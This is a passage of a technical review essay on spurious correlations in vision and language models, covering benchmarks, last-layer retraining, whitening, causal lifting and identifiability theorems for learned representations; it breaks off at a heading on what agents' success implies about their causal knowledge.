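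The paper also compared two ways of classifying pictures with CLIP: matching them to written labels and training a linear classifier on CLIP's output. Matching to labels was worse at handling ambiguous words and text in pictures but better at resisting spurious correlations. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on a small dataset learns that dataset's shortcuts, and a rich pretrained representation gives it more cues to choose from.

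To detect melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model adapted to pictures of skin lesions. The classifier associated reddish backgrounds with harmless lesions. When the researchers made the pictures redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on harmless lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A clinic whose camera or lighting made pictures redder could therefore miss many more melanomas.

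They then retrained the classifier after adding random variation to the pretrained output along the direction that represents redness. On redder pictures, its accuracy on melanomas now fell by about 5 points instead of 21. This counts in favour of pretraining, because the pretrained network had represented redness separately enough for the researchers to find and adjust it. But whether the classifier relied on redness depended on the much smaller set of labelled skin pictures.

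### Multimodal chat models

The models discussed so far only match pictures with labels. Chat models that accept images are much larger, train on more kinds of data, and can reason in words before they answer. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test of spurious correlations for these models. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human annotators then picked out the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, they generated pictures with and without the cue, and they kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue present.

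None of the 15 models did better than random guessing (40.7%) on the original 124 pictures. The best scored 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%.

The scores on the original pictures overstate the problem, because the researchers chose pictures that had fooled GPT-4o, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, although the researchers filtered these too. On them, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 50.0% and 51.5%, more than 30 points below their scores on ordinary questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original pictures from 16% to 25%, and warning it about misleading cues raised it to 42%.

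Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on generated pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, went from 35.2% to 78.4% on cases not included in the training. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn a general habit of looking past the dominant cue. But the same model lost about 14% on ordinary questions. It may have learned a cruder rule, that the obvious answer is wrong, which would raise its score on misleading pictures and lower it on normal ones. Even a model with the better habit might lose some accuracy on ordinary questions, because the dominant cue is usually right there.

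Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five leading models to count parts in pictures of familiar things with one part too many or too few, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers gave the normal object's number. The shortcut here is the object's identity, which almost always predicts the number of parts in web data. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models could count better than their first answers suggested.

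Newer models do much better on this test. In 2025 the best score was 20%. In spring 2026, a table of results for ByteDance's *Seed2.0* models gave these scores on the same benchmark, called VLMBias:

| Model | Score on VLMBias |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite (April version) | 80.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |

So the 2025 result no longer describes the best models, nor does it show a fixed limit of large-scale training. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The benchmark has been public since 2025, and a developer could raise a model's score by training it on altered logos and animals without making it less dependent on other shortcuts. General ability also predicts VLMBias scores poorly. In ByteDance's comparison, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, and the lowest on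 VLMBias.

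## Combining pretraining with causal knowledge

The skin-lesion classifier that failed on redder pictures needed only a new final layer, because the pretrained network beneath it already represented redness separately. This suggests that pretraining supplies the features and a small amount of causal knowledge determines which of them the classifier uses.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on Waterbirds, whose makers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 4,795 pictures:

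| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. The researchers' method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it on all the pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the network and discard its final linear layer, which turns features into a choice of class.
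3. From a held-out set, keep every picture in the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the other three.
4. Fit a new final layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The best earlier method reached 91.4%, but it required training the whole network with group labels for every training picture. Results also improved on three other datasets. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the shortcut is a word such as "never". In CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims.

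| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A user whose pictures resemble the training set would do better with the original classifier.

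A new final layer can only reweight features that the network already has, so the network must have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on data with no counterexamples, where every waterbird was on water, scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures but 94% on the grey ones. Pretraining probably explains much of this, since a final layer fitted to ImageNet features never tuned on the birds still reached 88.7%. However, in small networks trained from scratch, the right feature was hard to recover when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly and was much simpler, as with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph of a car or truck.

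Choosing the groups takes causal knowledge: someone has to know that the background doesn't determine the species and that the correlation between them may not hold in other data. In the balanced set, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, as if someone had assigned the backgrounds at random. Like removing camera traces, balancing protects only against a shortcut that someone already suspects.

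Better worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to skin lesions, where the shortcut is a patch in the picture. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. A classifier that simply labeled more lesions malignant would show the same pattern.

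### Which failures a pretrained start can fix

If pretrained networks already have the right features, one might expect ordinary fine-tuning to make use of them. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain why it often doesn't. They study logistic regression that starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which pretraining might supply, and continues by gradient descent on a fine-tuning set. If the inputs in that set lie in a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum, training ends at

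$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and the second term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$.

Suppose a pretrained model is fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs, using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. All the photographs were taken in daytime, so a feature for darkness is always zero, and so is the gradient for its weight. The weight keeps its pretrained value, so good pretraining can help with photographs taken at night. The indoor feature does vary in the fine-tuning data, so training moves its weight to the same final value wherever it started, and pretraining has no effect on this shortcut.

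Real networks behaved much like logistic regressions in experiments on altered ImageNet pictures. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness when a coloured tint predicted the class in training but not in testing, but they had a clear advantage when the test pictures were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, was 1.8 points. CLIP models had done better on that test without fine-tuning. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on ImageNet introduces ImageNet's own correlations.

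So pretraining and last-layer retraining should correct different errors. On satellite photographs, where the test photographs came from later years and some regions were rare in training, each method helped and the combination helped most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different photographs.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The researchers took pictures of women, used an image editor to change only the hair colour, from blond to another colour or the reverse, and kept both versions. This is close to an intervention on hair colour, and it means that gender, age and hairstyle no longer predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these pictures was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA's roughly 163,000 training pictures. It also worked on men, although the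 64 pictures included none. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

### Doing without group labels

Group labels are often unavailable because nobody knows what the shortcut is. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a correction that doesn't require them. Standard training of a final layer favours small weights. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to change the prediction, so training prefers it to an equally informative feature that varies less. If $v_k$ is the effect of feature direction $k$ on the prediction and $\lambda_k$ is its variance, the penalty is

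$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the same effect incurs a penalty 25 times smaller through the background. Whitening rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, so every direction has a variance of 1 and the background loses this advantage.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without group labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding it to last-layer retraining improved results on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets.

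Whitening doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but it assumes that shortcuts are the features that vary most. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that negation words may not fit the assumption. Whitening also removes only the preference for large features, not the correlation between the shortcut and the label. In their synthetic example, the weights on the true feature and the shortcut approach those of an ordinary regression as the amount of data grows. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and both features are nearly noise-free (standard deviation 0.1), the limiting weights, after adjusting for scale, are 0.97 on the true feature and 0.02 on the shortcut. With a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.40 and 0.24, so the classifier still relies heavily on the shortcut when the true feature is noisy.

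The adversarial method of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim uses a different kind of knowledge. They illustrate it with people who answer moral questions. A prediction of someone's answer combines a guess about who is likely to respond to the question with a guess about what such a person would say:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, u).$$

They assume that the second factor is the same in every population and let the adversary vary the first. This doesn't require labels for $u$, the respondent's values, but someone has to judge that people with the same values would answer alike in every population. The data can't confirm that judgment, because many pairs of factors produce the same $P(y \mid x)$.

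### When accurate predictions give the wrong treatment effect

Scientists increasingly use pretrained networks to label the outcomes of experiments. High accuracy is not enough, because the networks' errors may depend on the treatment.

Suppose a randomised trial tests whether a treatment makes ants groom more. Grooming truly occurs in 30% of the video clips of treated ants and 20% of the clips of untreated ants, so the effect is 10 points. Three imaginary classifiers label the clips:

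- Classifier A makes balanced errors on untreated ants, with 2% of clips missed and 2% false alarms. On treated ants it misses grooming in 6% of clips and has no false alarms, perhaps because a visible droplet confuses it.
- Classifier B misses grooming in 10% of clips and raises false alarms in another 10%, in both groups.
- Classifier C detects 90% of all grooming and raises false alarms in 5% of the clips without grooming, in both groups.

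| Labels from | Accuracy | Grooming, treated | Grooming, untreated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect observer | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Classifier A | 95% | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| Classifier B | 80% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Classifier C | 94% | 30.5% | 22% | 8.5 points |

The most accurate classifier gives the worst estimate. Filming more ants would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

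Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Lifting of Neural Representations*, state the condition that a classifier $g$ should meet:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y - g(X) \mid Z] = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome, $X$ the video, and $Z$ the treatment and other experimental settings. The errors must average zero under every setting. If they do, and true labels would have been enough to estimate the effect, the predicted labels give valid confidence intervals in large samples. Classifier B meets this condition for the treatment, while A is off by 6 points on treated ants.

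The main test uses ISTAnt, a set of ant-behaviour videos with nine possible backgrounds, recognisable by their pen marks. In a small labelled sample, a behaviour might by chance occur rarely on one background. A network could then learn never to predict it there, a mistake that a human observer would not make.

The proposed remedy, causal lifting, starts from a labelled experiment similar to the new one. It weights each training example so that, in the weighted data, the outcome no longer depends on the recorded settings. If grooming occurs in 10% of the clips on one background, the grooming clips get larger weights, so that clips with and without grooming count equally on that background. Backgrounds where grooming almost always or almost never occurs count for less overall. This is similar to balancing the Waterbirds groups. The causal knowledge again comes from people, who recorded the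 settings and judged that these settings should not influence the labelling.

Cadei and colleagues applied this to the pretrained network DINOv2, using labelled videos from their own experiment, which had worse lighting and different treatments than ISTAnt. They report the first valid estimates of treatment effects on ISTAnt without using any of its labels. Checking treatment effect estimates is a stricter test than worst-group accuracy because it tests the scientific conclusion.

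The remedy still depends on accuracy. Its goal is a representation that carries no information about the settings once the true outcome is known. Classifier C's predictions meet the corresponding requirement, since its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups, but the effect measured with it is only $0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$ times the true effect. Cadei and colleagues assume that some rule can recover the outcome from the video perfectly. Removing shortcuts guarantees less the further a classifier is from that rule.

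### Pretraining on simulated causal systems

Another option is to put the causal knowledge into the pretraining data. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe networks that take a table of treatments, outcomes and background variables and estimate the treatment's effect without further training. Developers train them by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
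2. Generate a table of ordinary observations from it.
3. Simulate interventions on the treatment in the same causal model to find the true effect.
4. Train the network to predict that effect from the observations alone.

Real observational data can't supply the answers for step 3, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same person under another treatment. Simulation is therefore nearly necessary, and collecting more real tables would not replace it.

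The network's causal assumptions come from the range of systems it trains on. One such network, CausalPFN, trained only on simulated systems whose recorded variables include every confounder. Given the sunny city's ice cream records, with shorts and purchases but no weather, it should report an effect of about 0.40, though the true effect is zero. Do-PFN's training included systems with hidden confounders, so that it can report more uncertainty when the data don't determine the effect.

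Stith and colleagues compared three of these networks with standard estimators on two datasets adapted from a study of job training, with simulated outcomes so the true effects are known. CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect were off by 17% and 24%. A carefully tuned conventional method, which fits separate models to treated and untreated people, was off by 28% and 4%. Do-PFN and CausalFM gave estimates close to zero, which were off by 88% to 95%. CausalPFN took about 18 seconds, not counting its pretraining, and the conventional method took about 30 minutes.

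CausalPFN's result is impressive for a network that had never seen these data, but the benchmark satisfied the assumption built into its training, because the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded variables. Other researchers have found that some of these networks give biased estimates, possibly because their simulated training systems contain too little confounding. As of 2026, nobody had published a study of what makes a good set of simulated systems. Developers of these networks still have to decide which causal assumptions are plausible, but they decide once for all later users.

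### Whether the need for causal knowledge depends on scale

Binkyte and colleagues make the most general case for combining pretraining with causal knowledge. They argue that models of any size need causal reasoning, because observational data alone generally can't show which dependencies are spurious. Scale only changes whether developers supply the causal assumptions explicitly or implicitly.

The ice cream example supports the premise, but the simulation of hospital readmissions only weakly supports the conclusion. It has six variables and no pretrained network. The explicit model was also bound to score best on explainability, because the measure is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital, which are the only inputs that model uses.

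The implicit method's advantage at the unseen hospital is also hard to interpret. The explicit model trained on two hospitals, while the implicit method trained on those two and four more simulated ones. The explicit model also kept the hospital as an input because hospital policy affects readmissions. Policy raised readmissions at both training hospitals but lowered them at the unseen one, so relying on a real cause may have hurt the explicit model's predictions.

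Their definition of implicit methods is also a problem because it includes training on diverse data. By that definition, CLIP's developers used a causal method when they collected 400 million varied images, so CLIP's robustness would be equal evidence for scale and for causal methods. A fairer test keeps the pretrained network fixed and varies only the knowledge added to it. The CelebA experiment with edited hair colours comes close to this, and its result favours adding the knowledge.

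## When prediction alone recovers the underlying variables

Retraining the last layer works only if the pretrained network already represents the right features in a form that a linear layer can use. Several theorems help explain why it might. Under stated conditions, a network that minimises an ordinary training loss must recover the variables that generated its data, up to a linear map, even without a built-in causal graph. These theorems are the best theoretical argument that scale produces causal variables inside a network.

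### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose that two independent factors, $z_1$ for the animal and $z_2$ for the background, each follow a standard normal distribution, and that an unknown function $g$ turns them into a picture. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right).$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

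$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which are independent standard normal variables too. A model built on these mixed factors therefore fits the pictures exactly as well as the true one, whatever $g$ is.

If the factors combine linearly, the problem arises only with normal distributions. Moran and Aragam cite a classical result that independent, non-normal factors are identifiable up to order and scale in this case. If $g$ is nonlinear, the problem extends to non-normal factors, because one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate the pair, and stretch the results back to the original distributions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent factors are not identifiable in the nonlinear case without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues made the same point in 2019 about disentanglement, the attempt to give each factor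 its own coordinate.

Data from a second domain can distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. Suppose this domain has the same $g$ and independent factors, but $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ has variance 1. The rotated factors now have covariance $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, so they are no longer independent and the wrong model fails. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the covariance is $1.5 \sin 2\theta$, which is zero only for rotations that reorder the factors or flip their signs. If both variances had risen to 4, no rotation would have been ruled out, so the variances of the factors have to change by different amounts between domains.

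It also helps to know which domain each picture came from. If the domains were merged, $z_1$ and $z_2$ would still be independent, so the trick of stretching, rotating and stretching back would work again.

This depends on the true factors staying independent. Animals and backgrounds aren't independent, because location influences both. If we allow causal links between factors, we can't reject $w_1$ and $w_2$ because their correlation is 0.6 in the second domain, since one might affect the other there. Causal representation learning therefore starts from a harder problem than the one solved using the second domain.

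### Learning from pairs of pictures

Contrastive learning gets extra information from pairs. The network learns to give similar representations to two related pictures, such as two crops of one photograph, and different representations to unrelated ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this can undo an unknown nonlinear $g$. They assume that $g$ is invertible, that the underlying variables form a vector $z$ spread evenly over a sphere, and that the related picture's vector $\tilde z$ follows

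$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. With unlimited unrelated pictures for comparison, the training loss measures the mismatch between this distribution and the one implied by the network's similarity scores.
2. A flexible enough network that minimises the loss matches the distribution exactly, so its representation preserves the dot product of any two underlying vectors, up to a constant.
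3. A map on a sphere that preserves dot products is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

So the nonlinear scrambling disappears but the rotation remains. The assumed distribution depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and rotating the axes does not change that angle.

Simulations with ten variables support this. A linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variation in the true variables, and at least 98% in a range of settings that broke the assumptions. But the fit dropped sharply when unrelated pictures were as alike as related ones. The representation was less reliable at recovering individual variables. In an unbounded space where the data or the network's similarity measure looked the same from every direction, the score for matching individual variables was between 44% and 60%, compared with 47% for the raw observations.

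Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that individual variables are recoverable if the differences between related pictures distinguish the variables' axes from other directions and the loss uses the matching distance measure. Choosing that measure requires some knowledge of how the data arose. CLIP departs further from the theorem's assumptions because it pairs photographs with captions, whereas the proof assumes that the same function generates both members of a pair.

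Cropping and recolouring a photograph should leave some things, such as the species, exactly as they were. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, build this in. They split the variables into content $c$, which is identical in both versions of a picture, and style $s$, which may differ. Content may cause style but not the reverse. The encoder $f$ minimises

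$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x) \rVert^2 - H(f(x)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. The first term rewards ignoring anything that changes between versions, and the second rewards keeping everything else. If the number of content variables is known and every style variable has some chance of changing, the result contains all the information about content and none of the information that belongs to style alone. The content comes out as a block, though. Within it, the variables may be mixed in any invertible way, including nonlinear ones.

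This theorem holds even when the variables are causally linked, which makes it more relevant to cows and grass. The causal knowledge now enters through the choice of alterations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret each altered picture as the result of an intervention on style, and say the choice of alterations is arguably a form of weak supervision.

In their experiments on rendered pictures, the choice of augmentation changed which variables the representation recovered. Each picture showed one of seven kinds of object, such as a cow or a teapot, under coloured lights against a coloured background. After training with small crops alone, the representation predicted the background colour perfectly, but predicted the object with an accuracy of 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. Two small crops of one picture usually share a background colour but may not share a recognisable piece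 of the object. Adding colour distortion raised the object score to 1.00 and lowered the background score to 0.02. Moving the object and light in the renderer, instead of cropping, also gave 1.00 for the object, because this did not alter its class.

### Ordinary classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extend the result to classifiers trained on labels in the standard way. They assume that each class $c$ has a typical vector $v_c$ on a sphere, and that the underlying vectors of its pictures scatter evenly around it, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}$. A short calculation for equally common classes shows why a linear map appears. The true log odds between two classes, and the log odds that a network computes from its representation $f(x)$ and final-layer weights $w_c$, are

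$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'})^\top z, \qquad \beta\,(w_c - w_{c'})^\top f(x),$$

where $\beta$ is a scale factor. A perfectly trained network makes the two equal for every pair of classes. If the class vectors point in enough different directions, these equations determine $z$ as a linear function of $f(x)$. For $d$ variables this takes at least $d + 1$ classes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes could suffice for hundreds of variables, while a classifier that only separates cows from camels is far outside the theorem.

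A network that recovers the underlying variables in this sense can still use shortcuts. If most cows stand on grass, the typical vector for "cow" points partly towards grass, and the network recovers both the animal and the ground and uses both. That fits the success of last-layer retraining. The assumption of even scatter also rules out shortcuts that match the label perfectly, the case where last-layer retraining had trouble.

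In simulations, linear recovery was nearly perfect for five variables (99.8%), but it fell to 82.1% for twenty variables, and to 65.5% for five variables when the classes were tightly clustered. Natural photographs surely have more than twenty underlying variables. Reizinger and colleagues also tested two standard ImageNet networks on factors labelled by human annotators, and a linear classifier predicted most of them better than chance. They concede that these factors are probably not the true variables, and that some, such as brightness, can be read from the pixels or from an untrained network. They also suggest that the shape information they found may mean that standard training reduces shortcut learning, but the presence of that information alone doesn't show this.

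### Next-token prediction

A language model predicts the next token $y$ (a word or part of one) from a context $x$ by

$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{f(x)^\top h(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x)^\top\left[h(y) - h(y_0)\right] = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)},$$

where $f$ turns the context into a vector, $h$ assigns a vector to each token, and $y_0$ is any fixed token. Two models that make identical predictions must agree on the right-hand side for every context and token. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, use this to prove that the parts of their representations that affect predictions match up to a linear map, even if one model has more dimensions than the other. The remaining parts can differ in any way at all.

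The result explains why certain regularities recur across language models. For instance, the step from "easy" to "easiest" often runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". But the result compares one model with another, and its proof doesn't involve underlying variables. Marconato and colleagues point out that the same parallels could hold between meaningless strings of characters. They also note that real models can't match the distribution of text exactly, because this formula gives every sequence a positive probability and some sequences never occur.

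Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do connect the representation to underlying variables. In their model, discrete concepts such as topic and tone, linked by any causal graph, generate both the context and the next token. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are all the possible combinations of concept values, then a model with perfect predictions has approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\left[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\right]_i + b,$$

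where $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant vector. They report results consistent with this from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of models.

The theorem has three limitations. First, the list of log probabilities has one entry per combination of concepts, so 20 yes-or-no concepts need 1,048,576 entries. A representation has perhaps a few thousand dimensions, in which case $A$ can't be inverted, and the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the concepts are readable from $f(x)$. Second, the proof requires that the tokens it compares differ very little in what they reveal about the concepts, but the entries of $A$ are built from those same differences. Third, the context and next token together must almost determine every concept. This excludes hidden causes that leave few traces in the data, such as a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient, and the argument against scale is most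 convincing for such causes.

### A linear map is not a causal model

The theorems differ in how far they go:

| Training | Main assumption about the data | What the network recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Variables spread evenly over a sphere, related pictures close together | All variables, up to a rotation or reflection |
| Altered copies (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Content never changes, each style variable sometimes does | The content variables, as one block |
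| Classification (Reizinger and colleagues) | Each class scatters evenly around a typical vector | All variables, up to a linear map |
| Next token, comparing models (Marconato and colleagues) | Both models make identical predictions | The same representation as the other model, up to a linear map, where it affects predictions |
| Next token, with concepts (Liu and colleagues) | Text almost determines the concepts | Approximately, a linear function of the concepts' log probabilities |

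None of these gives a network with one coordinate for the animal and another for the ground. If the representation holds their sum and difference, a linear layer can still extract the animal or the ground, but finding the right direction requires labels. That may be enough for a developer with a labelled task, but it is of little use to a scientist who doesn't yet know what the variables are.

Even separate variables would not show what causes what. Suppose a network has isolated $A$ and $B$, which are normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. Two structural causal models fit equally well:

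$$B := A + \text{noise of variance } 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad A := \tfrac{1}{2}B + \text{noise of variance } \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Under do(B = 5), the average of $A$ stays at 0 in the first model and moves to 2.5 in the second.

### What explicit methods require and deliver

Methods designed for causal representation learning usually use data from several environments in which some mechanisms differ. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the assumptions these methods need. Many earlier theorems require each intervention to affect only one variable, or require $g$ to be linear or polynomial, and several recover only which variables are upstream of others. The paper drops both requirements and still recovers the whole graph, provided the structural equations have additive normal noise or belong to one related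 class.

Recovering the variables this way requires widely varied environments. One of the two conditions on the environments requires $2n + m + 1$ environments, where $n$ is the number of variables and $m$ is the number of pairs that remain dependent once all the others are known. The cow example has three variables (location, animal and background) and two such pairs, so this condition would require nine environments, and the second would require more.

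The theorem also leaves some variables mixed, because it recovers each one only up to a function of itself and its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. In the cow example, the animal affects neither of the other two variables, so location counts as a surrounding parent. Even if all the conditions held, the method could return an "animal" variable that also changes with location. It would recover location without this mixing, which might allow a correction, but the result is still closer to recovery up to a linear map than the phrase "identifies the causal variables" suggests.

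It's also unclear how much of the recovery relies on causality. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 existing theorems are special cases of one result. Under that result, a method recovers a block of variables if it keeps all the information about them and enforces a property of theirs that stays the same across known parts of the data. The property need not come from an intervention, and might be the variables' exact values, as with altered copies of a picture, or only their distribution, as in two domains.

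Yao and colleagues simulated data in which the true causal chain was $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$. They gave $z_2$ a new distribution but let $z_3$ keep responding to the old value of $z_2$, which makes no sense as an intervention. A type of method designed for interventions worked anyway. Its learned block explained about 86% of the variation in $z_1$ and 87% in $z_3$, but only 6.5% in $z_2$.

This somewhat favours the case for scale, because ordinary varied data could supply such shared properties without experiments. But the method also requires information about which samples share a property, and a pooled web crawl, unlike a set of altered copies, mostly lacks it. Yao and colleagues add that discovering the graph, unlike discovering the variables, often requires explicitly causal assumptions.

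There is little evidence on how well explicit methods work on real images. Ng and colleagues tested their theory in simulations, and Zimmermann and colleagues used rendered scenes and outlines of pedestrians from real video, because nobody has access to the true variables behind natural photographs. Yao and colleagues used real videos of ants from the ISTAnt dataset, but the existing methods for multiple views or interventions did not directly apply to them. They instead trained a classifier on labelled frames with a penalty for unequal errors between videos. In one of two labelling schemes, this cut the average error in the estimated treatment effect from 100% of the true effect to 20%, although too strong a penalty made the results worse. The gain is useful, but it comes from a technique for generalising across domains and doesn't show that the network recovered the causal variables.

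### What counts as an intervention on a learned variable

If a method does return variables and a graph, we can check the graph by intervening on a variable and comparing the outcome with the prediction. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, found a difficulty with this check, which they illustrate with the pair $A$ and $B$ from above. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave the distribution of $A$ unchanged. Omar does something to the system and finds that $B$ is 5 but $A$ is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. She accepts an action as an intervention on $B$ alone only if $A$ keeps its distribution, which makes her prediction true by definition, even if $B$ causes $A$.

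Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable requirements for a rule that translates real actions into interventions in a model. They prove that any rule meeting all four is circular in this way, so the problem isn't just Sofia's carelessness. Under a circular rule, no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive observations. They also describe five rules that avoid the circularity, each of which fails at least one requirement.

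In ordinary science, protocols and background knowledge settle most disputes about what counts as intervening on a variable. A trial's protocol, for example, specifies what counts as giving the drug, but a coordinate in a neural network has no such protocol. If someone pastes a cow onto sand and the network's "animal" coordinate changes, the coordinate may partly encode the background, or the pasting may have changed the cow's edges and lighting. This problem affects both explicit methods and the search for causal variables in pretrained models. In both cases, the remedy is to decide which actions count before seeing the result.

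### Whether models converge on the same representation

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the most ambitious claim for scale, and it does not rely on the theorems' special assumptions. They proposed that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, and approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. If so, researchers in causal representation learning might be trying to engineer something that large models learn anyway.

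Reizinger and colleagues think linear recovery could explain the convergence, since two networks that each recover the true variables up to a linear map must match each other up to a linear map. But two networks can match without either recovering the true variables. Reizinger and colleagues also criticise earlier research on agreement between models for failing to connect the learned representations to the variables that generated the data. The theorem of Marconato and colleagues supports this criticism, because it shows that two language models with identical predictions will agree whether or not any underlying variables exist. For example, two models trained on the sunny city's sales records would agree perfectly, and both would overestimate the effect of shorts on ice cream sales.

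Agreement between an image model and a language model is better evidence, because the quirks that cameras and writers introduce each affect only one kind of data. But some confounders affect both. Photographs and stories both place cows on grass because cows often stand on grass, so the two models could converge on that association as easily as on the cow itself.

Even if two networks represent the same variables, they can use them differently and so behave differently. This may be one reason CLIP-style models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy differed so widely on UrbanCars.

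## What an agent's success implies about its causal knowledge

The identifiability theorems show what a network must have learned if it minimises a given training loss. Another approach is to infer what a system knows from its behaviour. A system that makes good decisions under enough different conditions may have to know what causes what, however it was trained. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

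### Low regret under many interventions

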